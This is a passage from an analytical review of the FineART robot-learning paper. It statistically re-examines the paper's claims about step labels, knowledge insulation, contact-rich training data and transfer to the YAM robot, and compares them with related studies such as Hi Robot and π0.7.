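Only the difference between using both methods and using neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even for that comparison, the data are compatible with a true advantage of 1 to 20 points.

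This test is slightly too cautious because it pools all the rollouts. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a robotics paper that also pools trials, notes that doing so treats outcomes from different tasks as interchangeable. In the FineART suite, most attempts at the shelf task succeed and none at the pegboard task do, so the outcomes are not interchangeable. Comparing rollouts within each task removes the variation between tasks. The gap between KI only and neither then also passes the threshold, at about 1%, but the gap for subtask training only still falls just short, at about 7%.

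Across all 600 rollouts, the two models with subtask training succeeded 79 times in 300 and the two without it 65 times in 300, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. The two models with KI succeeded 81 times and the two without it 63 times, a gap of 6.0 points. In a within-task comparison, chance would produce the KI gap about 3% of the time and the subtask gap 8% or 9% of the time. On this suite, the evidence for KI is somewhat stronger than the evidence for step labels, but neither is overwhelming.

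For someone deciding whether to pay for step labels, the most relevant comparison is between the model with both step labels and KI and the model with KI only, because KI costs nothing to add. The model with both had three more successes in 150. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends estimating the probability that one model is really better than another. Its method gives a probability of only about 65% that the model with both is better.

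More rollouts could settle the question, but it would take thousands. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per model. By the same kind of calculation, distinguishing 28% from 26% would take about 7,700. A difference that small would hardly matter in practice, unless larger effects on particular tasks were cancelling each other out.

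### Gains on some tasks, losses on others

Some cancelling did occur. The table counts successes on the easiest task, the hardest task and the two unfamiliar ones:

| Model | Cup on shelf | Tool into pegboard | Saucer and tool sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 18 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 12 of 50 |
| KI only | 24 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 5 of 50 |
| Subtask training only | 16 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 6 of 50 |
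| Neither | 18 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 4 of 50 |

On the unfamiliar tasks, adding subtask training to KI raised the count from 5 to 12. Choghari and colleagues conclude that the model needs both methods to keep the general knowledge from its earlier training. The results fit that conclusion, since neither method achieved much alone. But the counts are small. By an exact test, which suits small counts, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 12 and 5 about 11% of the time, and one as large as the gap between 12 and 4 about 5% of the time.

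These 50 rollouts are also limited evidence about unfamiliar tasks because they cover only two. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* explains that a claim about unseen objects depends on how many objects the researchers tried, and that repeating trials with the same object does not add to that number. The same reasoning applies to tasks. The saucer task is also close to familiar work, because the dataset contains many examples of picking up cups and setting them down.

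By contrast, subtask training lowered the success rate for putting a cup on a shelf. With KI in both models, the rate fell from 96% without subtask training to 72% with it. Chance would produce a gap this large about 5% of the time. Without KI, the rate fell from 72% to 64%. Choghari and colleagues suggest that subtask training may hinder the robot on a task with a single step.

One possible explanation is that a one-step task leaves nothing to plan, so writing a subtask can only introduce mistakes. Another is that the models with subtask training had less practice at moving, because planning examples made up 30% of their training samples. Running the same model in flat mode, without written subtasks, could separate these explanations. If the success rate recovered, the written subtasks would be the likely cause.

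Towel folding shows the clearest benefit from subtask training in the suite. Without KI, the model folded the towel in 11 of 25 rollouts with subtask training and in 1 without it. If subtask training had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur about 0.2% of the time. With KI but no subtask training, the model succeeded 4 times.

The towel task accounts for nearly all of subtask training's apparent benefit when KI is off. The model with only subtask training had 11 more successes than the model with neither method, and 10 of those were on the towel task. On the other five tasks combined, it had 26 successes, compared with 25 for the model with neither method.

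Step labels could plausibly help with folding because the towel needs two folds, and the robot has to recognise from the current images whether it has already made the first. The model with neither method averaged 58.5% progress, a little beyond the end of the first fold, while the model with subtask training averaged 86.0%. Naming the current step during training may have taught the backbone to distinguish a towel that has been folded once from one that hasn't been folded. The cup task, by contrast, needs only one movement from table to shelf.

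No model put the tool into the pegboard holder. The progress rates show that the problem is the last stage. A rollout that fails only at the insertion scores 75%, and the model with KI alone averaged 72%, so at least 22 of its 25 attempts carried the tool to the board and failed there. The models work from small images and have no touch sensors, so they may lack the precision this task needs. Since no model succeeded, the pegboard task lowers every model's average success rate and doesn't distinguish the models on that measure.

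Results differed only slightly on the flower task. The model succeeded in 6 of 25 attempts with KI alone, 4 with subtask training alone, and 3 with neither. Choghari and colleagues think subtask training may make the model too sensitive to the wording of instructions on the two insertion tasks. But with so few successes, there may be no real difference between the methods.

### Removing the contact-rich recordings

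Choghari and colleagues also tested whether the harder, contact-rich recordings improve the robot's performance more generally. They trained another model for the same number of steps, but only on pick-and-place and sorting tasks. Its success rate was 14.0%, compared with 24.7% for the model trained on the full dataset. Both models had subtask training, and neither had KI.

Chance would produce a drop of this size about 2% of the time, so the removal probably did harm. The results by task show where:

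| Task | Successes, full data | Successes, reduced data | Progress, full data | Progress, reduced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on shelf | 16 | 17 | 77.0% | 88.0% |
| Fold towel | 11 | 0 | 86.0% | 29.5% |
| Flower in vase | 4 | 2 | 66.0% | 67.0% |
| Tool into pegboard | 0 | 0 | 49.0% | 58.0% |
| Cup on saucer | 3 | 0 | 69.0% | 56.0% |
| Sort tools | 3 | 2 | 58.5% | 67.0% |
| All six | 37 | 21 | 67.6% | 60.9% |

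Towel folding accounts for 11 of the 16 lost successes. On the other five tasks, successes fell from 26 to 21 out of 125, a difference that chance would produce about 40% of the time. But average progress on those tasks rose from 63.9% to 67.2%.

Choghari and colleagues write that every task except the shelf "degrades substantially", but progress on the pegboard and on tool sorting improved by about nine points each. They write that the remaining data still nominally cover the test tasks, and infer that "long-tail diversity, not merely category coverage, drives generalization".

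The towel result doesn't support that inference. The researchers define the long tail as the five contact-rich kinds of work, the largest of which is textiles, at 126.0 hours. Removing the long tail took out nearly all the examples of folding, the skill the test required, though a few folding steps may remain in tasks that count as sorting, such as putting away laundry. It also took out the insertion recordings, which were the closest training examples for the flower and pegboard tasks.

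The saucer and tool-sorting tasks are a fairer test of the diversity claim, because both consist of picking things up and putting them in the right place, which the reduced dataset still covers. With that dataset, total successes on the two tasks fell from 6 to 2 out of 50. Diverse data may have helped, but differences of this size are common by chance. Progress fell on the saucer task and rose on tool sorting.

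Another group could use the released data to test whether practice at other contact-rich work carries over to cloth. It could remove the tool, cable, alignment and insertion recordings, keep the textile ones, and check whether towel folding gets worse. A decline would suggest that it does. For now, the experiment supports only the conclusion that a robot needs folding data to learn to fold.

Choghari and colleagues also list six striking moments from the rollouts, such as a robot turning back from the wrong bin and another picking up a cup it had knocked over. They present these as examples and do not report how often they occurred. Three of the six came from models without subtask training, so step labels are not needed for such behaviour. In another, the model trained without the contact-rich recordings steadied the vase with the left arm while inserting the flower with the right.

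### Left, right or middle

The donut test has the clearest result of all the ALOHA trials. Three bins stand on the table, and an instruction such as "put donut into the left bin" specifies the left, middle, or right one. Only the position word identifies the correct bin, so a model that ignores language can't reliably succeed.

The model with subtask training put the donut in the correct bin in all 25 rollouts. The model without it succeeded in 8 (32%) and put the donut in the wrong bin in the other 17. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a million times. The model with subtask training could still fail sometimes, however. *Physical AI* gives a lower confidence limit of 83.2% on the success rate for 20 successes in 20 trials, and the same method gives about 86% for 25 in 25.

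With three bins, a robot that guessed would be right about a third of the time, or in about 8 of 25 rollouts. The model without subtask training could grasp the donut and drop it in a bin every time, but the position word seems to have had no influence on which bin the model used. It may have picked bins at random, or it may have favoured one bin throughout, which would give about the same score if the instructions named each bin equally often.

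Much of this difference comes from how the two models were trained. A model trained only on whole-task instructions can do well by recognising the scene. But many step labels identify one object among several by colour or position, so a model trained on them has to connect "left" with a place on the table to predict the operator's movements.

Putting a donut in a bin is a single step, so the model had no sequence to plan. The benefit here comes from richer language during training. More specific whole-task instructions might therefore achieve some of the same effect, and they would cost far less than labelling every step. Choghari and colleagues did not train a model on such instructions. They call the dense annotations "critical for spatial grounding", but the test supports this only in comparison with FineART's own whole-task labels.

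KI was off in both models. This isolates the effect of subtask training but doesn't show how a model with KI alone would have done. KI is advertised as improving instruction-following, among other benefits. If the original π0.5 already connected "left" with the left side of the table, training without KI may have weakened that connection, and KI might have preserved it without any step labels. With KI on, the gain from subtask training could then be smaller than the published 68 points.

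### Preparing breakfast with and without help

The breakfast task tests whether the robot can carry out a longer sequence. It has to put a plate on a tray, then put a slice of bread, a pink donut and a blue donut on the plate in any order. The dataset contains each step, but no recording of the full sequence.

Choghari and colleagues used the same two models as in the donut test, both without KI. In one condition, the robot worked alone, with the subtask-trained model writing its own steps and the other model acting directly on the instruction for the whole task. In the other condition, a person gave both models the steps one at a time, moving on only after judging that the robot had finished the current one.

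| Model | Robot works alone | Person supplies each step |
|---|---|---|
| With subtask training | 0 of 25 (0%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Without subtask training | 0 of 25 (0%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |

The gap between 76% and 16% is far too large to plausibly be due to chance. If the task's seven stages were equally difficult and independent, these rates would correspond to about 96% and 77% success per stage.

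One of the models had a direct advantage in this test because it had been trained on step descriptions like the ones the person supplied, while the other had not. It's unsurprising that this model followed them better, but the result is still useful because it means people can direct a robot through a new combination of familiar steps without recording new demonstrations.

The researchers conclude that subtask training caused the gap between the two models, since both received identical guidance. That is right, but the model with subtask training also needed the guidance to succeed. Subtask training without guidance produced no successes, guidance without subtask training produced 4, and the two together produced 19.

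The headline figure of 76% measures how reliably the robot carries out the correct step when a person chooses it and decides when it is finished. It does not measure planning, because the part of the network that writes subtasks was switched off. In the paper's summary, Choghari and colleagues say that the figure involves "step-by-step human subtask guidance", but they leave out the 0% for the robot working alone. They also refer to "unseen long-horizon tasks", although the result comes from a single task, breakfast, and only the sequence was new. They describe long tasks more carefully in the announcement, where they write that the model "supports step-by-step guidance" for them.

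When the robot worked alone, subtask training made almost no difference to progress either. The model that wrote its own steps averaged 54.9% and the model that wrote none averaged 54.3%, a little under four of the seven stages for both. Choghari and colleagues explain that one mistake was enough to stall a rollout. These models could still succeed occasionally, since zero successes in 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 14%, though not with one close to 76%.

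The person both chose the next step and recognised when the current one was complete, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of the two. Recognising completion may have mattered a great deal, because the software does not detect when a step is finished. A further test could have the model write the steps while a person only signals when each is done. A high success rate would suggest that timing is the main weakness, and a low one would suggest that the problem is the model's choice of steps or its wording of them.

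Choghari and colleagues also did not test their best checkpoint, which had both subtask training and KI, on breakfast with ALOHA. It had the highest average success rate in the six-task suite and the most successes on unfamiliar tasks, so it might have done better without a person's guidance than the version they tested. A copy fine-tuned for the YAM robot did complete some breakfasts unguided. Running the original checkpoint for another 25 rollouts on ALOHA would show whether the 0% applies to the FineART-VLA design or only to the version without KI.

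## Does the training carry over to a different robot?

Mid-training on FineART improved results on YAM, a two-armed robot that does not appear in the dataset. After the same amount of training on YAM, FineART-VLA succeeded 12 to 20 percentage points more often than its base model, the public π0.5. However, models mid-trained on YAM recordings did about as well as FineART-VLA. No experiment on YAM tested whether step labels caused the improvement.

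### A different arrangement of the arms

ALOHA's arms face each other across the table, while YAM's both face the back of it. Each arm on both robots has six joints and a gripper, so the commands have the same format, but similar movements put the grippers in different places. When both arms stretch forward, ALOHA's grippers meet over the middle of the table, whereas YAM's travel side by side towards the back. A model trained on ALOHA therefore has to relearn how to reach a cup and how to pass an object between grippers when it controls YAM.

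The steps of a task, such as the order of folds in a towel, don't depend on where a robot's arms are. If mid-training teaches a model these steps, a small number of YAM episodes might be enough to teach it the new movements.

To test this, Choghari and colleagues fine-tuned their best ALOHA checkpoint, which had both subtask training and knowledge insulation (KI), for 5,000 steps on YAM recordings. The recordings covered five of the six tasks in the ALOHA suite, all except sorting tools. They made four versions, using 10, 25, 50 or 250 episodes per task. They repeated the process with three other starting points: π0.5 without mid-training, a model mid-trained on ABC-130K, and a model mid-trained on MolmoAct2's data. They tested each fine-tuned model with 25 rollouts per task, 125 in total.

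| Starting point | 10 episodes per task | 25 | 50 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineART-VLA | 14.4% | 26.4% | 27.2% | 33.6% |
| π0.5 without mid-training | 2.4% | 6.4% | 8.0% | 18.4% |
| Mid-trained on ABC-130K | 24.8% | 25.6% | 34.4% | 24.0% |
| Mid-trained on MolmoAct2's data | 20.8% | 19.2% | 22.4% | 24.8% |

These success rates are low, but so were the ones on ALOHA, where the same FineART-VLA checkpoint succeeded in 35 of 125 rollouts (28.0%) on these five tasks without any fine-tuning for them. With 25 YAM episodes per task, the model did about as well on the new robot as on the one it was trained for.

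With 125 rollouts per model, two success rates usually have to differ by about 11 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The next table shows FineART-VLA's lead or deficit in percentage points, with the probability of getting a gap at least that large by chance in brackets.

| FineART-VLA compared with | 10 episodes per task | 25 | 50 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without mid-training | +12.0 (under 0.1%) | +20.0 (under 0.1%) | +19.2 (under 0.1%) | +15.2 (0.6%) |
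| ABC-130K | −10.4 (4%) | +0.8 (89%) | −7.2 (22%) | +9.6 (9%) |
| MolmoAct2's data | −6.4 (18%) | +7.2 (17%) | +4.8 (38%) | +8.8 (13%) |

The benefit over π0.5 is well established at every amount of data. Of the eight gaps between FineART-VLA and the models mid-trained on YAM recordings, only one is statistically significant at the 5% level, and it favours ABC-130K. Choghari and colleagues attribute this gap to having only ten episodes per task, which they say are too few to adapt movements learned on ALOHA. That is plausible, since FineART-VLA also completed fewer stages with ten episodes, 45.9% against 63.0% for the ABC-130K model.

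### Ten times less data than what?

According to the paper's summary, FineART-VLA "matches baseline performance" on the new robot with a tenth of the fine-tuning data. FineART-VLA reached 26.4% with 25 episodes per task, while the baseline, π0.5 without mid-training, reached 18.4% with 250.

"Matches" is a fair word for this result. The trials don't show that FineART-VLA was better with a tenth of the data, because chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 33 and 23 successes about 13% of the time. The factor of ten depends on which amounts of data the researchers tested. If FineART-VLA's success rate rises smoothly between 10 and 25 episodes per task, it would reach 18.4% at about 14, making the saving about eighteenfold.

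By the same calculation, the YAM datasets reduce the number of episodes needed even more, by a factor of 25. With only 10 episodes per task, the ABC-130K model reached 24.8% and the MolmoAct2 model 20.8%, compared with 18.4% for the baseline with 250. A laboratory with a YAM robot could therefore get a similar advantage by starting from one of these models instead.

FineART's result shows that recordings from one robot can help train another, which is especially useful to a laboratory whose robot has no large open dataset. But the experiment tests only one new robot, YAM, which has two arms with the same number of joints as ALOHA's. A robot with one arm or with fingered hands would be a harder test.

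The comparison also depends on the length of fine-tuning, which was 5,000 steps regardless of the amount of data. If an episode lasts 30 seconds and each step uses 64 samples, fine-tuning on 50 episodes in total would sample each frame about seven times on average, while fine-tuning on 1,250 would sample only about a quarter of the frames. The model without mid-training had the most to learn, so 5,000 steps may have been too few for it to make full use of the larger dataset. Longer fine-tuning might raise its 18.4% and shrink the tenfold saving.

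Cowling (2026) met the same problem while fine-tuning π0.5 for *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*. Cowling trained for 6,000 steps at every data size and noted that published configurations use 20,000 to 30,000 or more. The success rate stopped rising after 25 demonstrations, but Cowling did not conclude that more data had stopped helping, because each frame also appeared less often in training as the dataset grew.

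Another design increases the number of training steps with the amount of data. *LocoManiLab* (2026), which tests models for humanoid robots, used 1,000 steps for 10 demonstrations per task and 10,000 steps for 100. Even with more training steps, doubling the data from 50 to 100 demonstrations improved π0.5 on simple tasks but not on tasks that combine several actions. A second model, GR00T N1.7, did not improve on either kind.

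### How a much simpler task compares

Cowling's experiment gives a sense of how many demonstrations a robot needs for something easy. A low-cost SO-101 arm had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red balls. Cowling trained four kinds of model on 12 to 200 demonstrations. ACT and Diffusion Policy had no previous robot training, while SmolVLA and π0.5 did. Each success rate below comes from 20 to 50 rollouts:

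| Model | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

With 25 demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded 70% of the time here, compared with 6.4% on YAM with 25 episodes per task, but the two tests were very different. Each of Cowling's models learned one task with one arm, and dropping an object into a basket doesn't require much accuracy. The YAM models had to learn five tasks at once, including folding a towel twice and fitting a tool into a pegboard holder, which no model managed on ALOHA.

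The ball task also shows that earlier training can matter less as the number of demonstrations grows. π0.5 was far ahead of ACT with 12 or 25 demonstrations, but had no measurable advantage from 100 onwards. On YAM, FineART-VLA's success rate was six times that of π0.5 with 10 episodes per task and less than twice as high with 250, though it still led by 15 points. Choghari and colleagues did not test a small model trained from scratch, such as ACT, which might be a strong alternative for a laboratory that can record 250 episodes of each task.

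Fine-tuning settings can matter more than the amount of data. When Cowling trained π0.5's whole action expert, the robot succeeded in 130 of 200 rollouts. With LoRA, a method that saves memory, it succeeded in 4 of 110. One LoRA model trained with a tenfold higher learning rate succeeded in 5 of 10, so the earlier failures were probably due to the settings rather than to LoRA itself. Anyone adapting FineART-VLA on a small chip will probably need to tune these settings. The same issue could affect the YAM comparison, because Choghari and colleagues fine-tuned all four starting points identically, and settings that suit a model already trained on FineART may not suit the original π0.5.

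### Which models keep improving?

The success rate of π0.5 without mid-training rose with each increase in data, from 2.4% to 6.4%, 8.0% and 18.4%. This contradicts the paper's claim that FineART-VLA is the only checkpoint whose success rate "increases monotonically". π0.5 was the only one of the four checkpoints whose progress rate always improved, while FineART-VLA's fell from 55.9% to 53.7% between 25 and 50 episodes per task.

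FineART-VLA's unbroken rise in success also depends on a difference of one rollout, from 33 successes with 25 episodes per task to 34 with 50. Cowling checked an operator's scores against the robot's recordings and had to switch 22 of 1,340 results between success and failure. At that rate, a set of 125 rollouts would contain about two scoring mistakes, enough to turn the rise into a fall.

The ABC-130K model had the highest success rate in the experiment, 34.4% (43 successes) with 50 episodes per task. FineART-VLA's best result was one success lower. With 250 episodes per task, the ABC-130K model dropped to 30 successes. A change that large would happen by chance about 7% of the time, so the drop may not be real.

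The ABC-130K model's decline with more data may also reflect one unlucky training run, since Choghari and colleagues fine-tuned each starting point only once at each amount of data. Cowling trained several copies of each model, and some differed greatly. With 100 demonstrations, one copy of Diffusion Policy succeeded in 6 of 10 rollouts and another in none of 20. SmolVLA's dip after 50 demonstrations had a different cause. The arm never started to move in more of its rollouts, but its success rate in the others stayed roughly level. Uneven curves are common in experiments of this size, and a second fine-tuning run would be the simplest way to check whether the ABC-130K model's decline is real.

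### Did the datasets compete on equal terms?

All three mid-trained models had 300,000 steps of mid-training followed by the same fine-tuning. It is hard to tell how similar their training was otherwise, since the paper's appendix gives detailed settings, including KI and task sampling, only for the FineART runs. Subtask training must have differed, because neither YAM dataset has step labels throughout.

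The training steps also covered a different share of each dataset. If each run used 64 samples per step and all the recordings have 30 frames a second, the runs sampled about 10% of FineART's frames, 5% of ABC-130K's and 25% of MolmoAct2's.

FineART had two advantages over the other datasets. Choghari and colleagues tested four FineART checkpoints on an ALOHA suite that included the same five tasks and chose the best one, whereas they report only one mid-trained model for each of the other datasets. Two of the five tasks also appear word for word in FineART's labels.

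The other datasets were recorded with the same kind of arms as the test robot, but not necessarily in similar surroundings. Allshire and colleagues recorded ABC-130K with the arms enclosed on three sides by white walls, which keep the background nearly constant. *MolmoAct2* (2026) used a custom YAM set-up. In their conclusion, Choghari and colleagues call their test robot a "Mobile YAM", so the camera views and workspace probably differed from both. Before any fine-tuning, the models mid-trained on these datasets failed all 125 of their rollouts and completed only about a fifth of the stages, so training on the same kind of arms was not enough for them to complete the tasks.

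The YAM datasets compare better on progress rates than on success rates. With 50 episodes per task, the ABC-130K model's failed rollouts completed 59% of the stages on average, compared with 36% for FineART-VLA's. With 250 episodes, both figures were about 54%. FineART-VLA seems to have needed more episodes to get through the early stages reliably, as one would expect of a model moving to unfamiliar arms.

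The results aren't enough to rank the three datasets or to separate the effect of FineART's labels from that of its recordings. The researchers already have a FineART model trained with KI but without subtask training. Fine-tuning it on the same YAM episodes would show how much the step labels contribute on a new robot, with no new mid-training needed.

### Picking out a cable

In a further test, the robot had to put a cable into a bin while a bread roll and a donut lay nearby as distractors. None of the three objects appeared in the YAM fine-tuning data. Choghari and colleagues ran the FineART-VLA and ABC-130K models 25 times at each amount of data:

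| Starting point | 10 episodes per task | 25 | 50 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineART-VLA | 36% | 44% | 44% | 60% |
| Mid-trained on ABC-130K | 52% | 28% | 4% | 20% |

FineART-VLA was almost certainly the better of the two models with 50 and 250 episodes per task, since chance would produce gaps this large less than 1% of the time. Its improvement from 9 successes to 15 is less certain, because chance would produce one that large about 16% of the time. The ABC-130K model's fall from 13 successes to 1 is far too large to be explained by chance in the rollouts.

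Choghari and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overwrote what the ABC-130K model had learned. One difficulty is that every version was fine-tuned for the same 5,000 steps, so more episodes didn't mean more updates to the weights. However, a model may learn 50 episodes almost perfectly early on, and then its errors and weight updates become small. With 1,250 varied episodes, the updates would stay larger for longer. KI might also have protected FineART-VLA from overwriting, if the ABC-130K model lacked it.

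The scores don't show how often the robot picked the wrong object, although the researchers present the task as a test of picking the right one. Picking up the cable earns 50% progress, and putting it in the bin earns the rest. FineART-VLA's best version had 60% success and 64% progress, so two rollouts failed after the robot picked up the cable and eight failed before. In those eight, the robot may have grabbed the donut or tried for the cable and missed. Cables are thin and flexible, and FineART includes practice at handling them, so part of the model's advantage may come from better gripping. Repeating the test without distractors would separate gripping the cable from choosing it.

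The objects were also new only relative to the fine-tuning data. FineART includes preparing breakfast with bread and donuts, so its model had already been trained on similar objects with ALOHA.

### Tasks without any YAM episodes

Choghari and colleagues also tested one fine-tuned copy of FineART-VLA on two tasks for which it had no YAM episodes. Without human guidance, it prepared breakfast in 7 of 25 rollouts and sorted two tools into the right bins in 3 of 25. With so few trials, the true success rates could be anywhere from about 14% to 48% for breakfast and from 4% to 30% for the tools.

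The researchers call this zero-shot generalization in the paper's summary. Zero-shot usually means doing a task without any training examples of it, but here it means without examples of it on YAM, after fine-tuning on five other YAM tasks. In the results table, "zero-shot" refers to models that weren't fine-tuned on the team's YAM recordings, and the researchers didn't test FineART-VLA that way. The experiment gives no evidence that someone could download the model and run it on a new robot without recording any episodes.

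Tool sorting is the stricter test because FineART has recordings of every step of the breakfast task but none of sorting tools by type. Before it was fine-tuned for YAM, the same checkpoint sorted the tools in 7 of 25 rollouts on ALOHA. The lower count on YAM may be due to the new robot or to chance.

The breakfast result is surprising because a FineART model working alone on ALOHA had failed all 25 attempts at the same task. Chance would produce a difference as large as 0 versus 7 successes only about 1% of the time. However, the ALOHA version had neither KI nor fine-tuning on the five tasks, and either could explain the improvement. Two of those tasks involve picking up a cup and setting it down in a particular place, which is useful practice for putting a plate on a tray, so Choghari and colleagues overstate the difference when they call the five tasks "unrelated" to breakfast.

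Some evidence suggests that the planning carried over too. In the breakfast task, the model wrote a subtask to adjust the tray and then realigned it. Annotators had labelled that action in FineART, but it never occurred in the YAM episodes, so the model must have learned it in its earlier training. This illustrates how a step described in words can carry over to different arms, although the researchers don't report how often it happened.

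Choghari and colleagues' announcement says that FineART-VLA "generalizes to multi-stage tasks on new hardware". For tasks absent from the fine-tuning data, the evidence is 10 successes in 50 rollouts of one model. None of the comparison models was tested on the breakfast or tool-sorting tasks on YAM, so the trials don't establish whether mid-training on FineART was necessary. π0.5 had already been trained on household work with several robots, and the ABC-130K model might also have completed the breakfast task in some rollouts after the same fine-tuning. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know which of the five fine-tuning tasks made the transfer possible. Fine-tuning more copies of the model, each with a different task left out, would help to find out.

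## Do other studies find that detailed instructions help robots?

Most do, but the average gains they report are much smaller than FineART's headline figures. The best results often come from combining detailed instructions with short ones. Several 2026 models also use information that is hard to put into words, such as images of the desired result.

### Mixing short and detailed instructions

Hu and colleagues started with 972,247 recordings from ten open robot datasets. Many were near-duplicates, so software grouped similar recordings of each task and selected 47,159 representative ones. A vision-language model drafted a detailed description of each, and people corrected the drafts against the video. The average instruction grew from 9 words to 97. Each of these instructions covers a whole recording, unlike a FineART label, which describes one step.

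The researchers then trained robot models on different mixtures of plain and detailed instructions. They tested the models in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, with 20 episodes per task. The table gives success rates in the easier of two test settings. RDT is the smaller collection of recordings and AlohaMix is the larger. OFT and GR00T are two ways of producing movements.

| Training instructions | RDT, OFT | RDT, GR00T | AlohaMix, OFT |
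|---|---|---|---|
| Plain only | 61.5% | 55.1% | 71.8% |
| One detailed to two plain | 74.1% | 61.7% | 82.8% |
| Equal shares | 73.9% | 69.4% | 86.8% |
| Two detailed to one plain | 70.4% | 65.9% | 80.9% |
| Detailed only | 62.9% | 62.1% | 78.3% |

Across both settings, detailed instructions alone beat plain ones by 1.4 to 8.1 percentage points. If the test covered all 50 RoboTwin tasks, each rate is based on 1,000 episodes, and gaps under about 4 points could be due to chance. The best mixtures beat plain instructions by 11 to 15 points, far too much to be due to chance.

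Hu and colleagues think short instructions teach the model what the goal is, in wording close to what a user would say, while detailed ones teach it how to move. A model trained only on 97-word descriptions gets little practice with short commands.

The recordings themselves may also explain part of the result. In AlohaMix, the plain set had 86,662 recordings and the detailed set only 5,872, chosen partly for quality, so a mixture would combine the variety of the first with the detail of the second. However, the researchers write elsewhere that they applied the mixture only while fine-tuning on RoboTwin recordings, which makes it hard to tell how much this imbalance mattered.

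They also tested a real two-armed robot, with ten trials for each version of a task and partial credit for unfinished attempts. The average score out of 100 was 49.9 with plain instructions, 54.4 with detailed ones and 62.7 with an equal mix of the two. The equal mix improved most on plain instructions when the command specified an object's pose (24 to 47), its colour (22 to 40) or the direction of approach (60 to 78). FineART's donut test showed a similar benefit for position words.

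Detailed instructions alone didn't help on two tasks that needed no such details. The score for clearing a table was 70, against 72 with plain instructions, and the score for stacking blocks was 35 with either. The mixture scored 84 and 40.

FineART-VLA's score on the shelf task also fell, from 96% to 72%, when subtask training was added. Unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain the drop, because the shelf instruction appears word for word among FineART's step labels. Mistakes in writing subtasks, or less practice at moving, are more likely causes. Still, the model learned to move only from step labels, so adding whole-task instructions to its movement examples would be worth trying.

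### Which details help depends on the task

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of detailed description in *How to Instruct Your Robot*. A vision-language model described each clip's physical motion, its scene, the posture of the arm, or the purpose of the step, in at most two sentences. The researchers trained versions of π0.5 on each kind of description and one on short task labels alone.

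Descriptions of motion raised average success on 17 simulated kitchen tasks only from 44% to 46%, but some tasks improved much more. Success at sliding a dishwasher rack rose from 38% to 75%, and success at placing a mug in a coffee machine rose from 29% to 60%. Descriptions of posture and purpose were less useful there. In a second simulator, scene descriptions added 13 points on picking tasks, and descriptions of purpose added 8 points on putting one object next to another.

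Choosing the best kind of description for each kitchen task would raise average success to 52%. This figure is probably a little too high, because the best of several noisy scores is often high partly by chance. The researchers trained a small second model to write a suitable description from the first camera images, and average success reached 49%.

They also measured which words the action expert attended to. In one example, the model trained on short labels gave almost all its attention to a marker at the start of the text and very little to the instruction. After training on motion descriptions, its attention spread to object names, verbs and directions. A model that uses its instruction as little as the short-label model did would behave much like the FineART model that ignored the position word when putting donuts in bins.

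A further test used 18 longer tasks made of familiar steps, with 20 episodes each:

| Instructions during the task | Trained on short labels | Trained on detailed descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| One instruction for the whole task | 13% | 15% |
| Correct step supplied each time | 19% | 22% |
| Description from the second model at each step | not tested | 18% |

Supplying the steps one at a time added 6 or 7 points. The more detailed training added only 2 or 3, which could be chance with 360 episodes per figure. In FineART's breakfast test, by contrast, training on step labels made a very large difference when a person supplied the steps. This is probably because Kim and colleagues' comparison model was trained on short tasks and had already learned single-step instructions, while FineART's had learned only instructions for whole tasks.

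### Who should choose the next step?

Black and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing subtasks for π0.5, always with the same control stage. Mobile robots put dishes in a sink, stored items in a drawer, put away laundry and made a bed in mock homes that were not in the training data. Each version had about ten trials per task, and the scoring gave partial credit for incomplete tasks.

The model scored higher with its own subtasks than with those chosen by a human expert, which the researchers had included as an upper bound. They give the scores only in charts. With about 40 trials per version, the safest conclusion is that the model's subtasks were at least as good as the expert's. A version trained without subtask examples and run on the robot without subtasks did significantly worse than the full model.

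The planner learned partly from the choices of experts who steered the trained robot by typing one subtask after another. These examples made up only about 11% of the planning examples from mobile robots, but performance dropped significantly without them.

FineART's labels describe what human operators did but don't record which commands work when a trained model is moving the arms. This may be one reason the version of FineART-VLA tested on ALOHA failed all 25 breakfast attempts when it worked alone. π0.5's scores give credit for unfinished tasks, so they are more comparable to that version's 54.9% progress on breakfast than to its 0% success. FineART-VLA's interactive mode would let other groups collect examples of commands that work with a trained model.

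Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, used two networks, a planner to choose steps and another to move the robot. The planner chose a new command every second, or immediately when a person spoke. Its training data included requests that another model had generated to match the recordings, such as "Can you get me something sweet?" for a recording of a robot picking up chocolate.

The team tested three robots at clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. The person scoring the trials did not know which method was running. The planner's commands fitted the request and the scene over 40% more often than those of GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. A single-stage model trained on the same invented requests also did worse, and often cleared everything when a user asked it to clear only the yellowish things. This comparison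 is good evidence for a separate planning step, because both models were trained on similar language.

In *Hi Robot*, the control model made almost no mistakes when a human expert gave the commands, so most failures came from planning. Planning was also the weakness in FineART's breakfast test, but π0.5's planner did at least as well as a person. This may be because π0.5 performed tasks from its training data in new rooms, whereas breakfast was a new sequence and the requests in *Hi Robot* could change halfway through. A person may have a larger advantage over a planning model when the order of steps is unfamiliar.

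Neither study compared using one network for both planning and moving with using two separate networks under otherwise equal conditions, so they don't show whether FineART-VLA gains anything from using one.

### Alternatives to written steps

Physical Intelligence has added other kinds of guidance since π0.5. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) write that describing recordings in more detail "is not enough". For example, "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grasp the handle, and the look of a neatly folded shirt is hard to describe. Their model can also receive a generated image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, along with notes on the speed and quality of each training episode.

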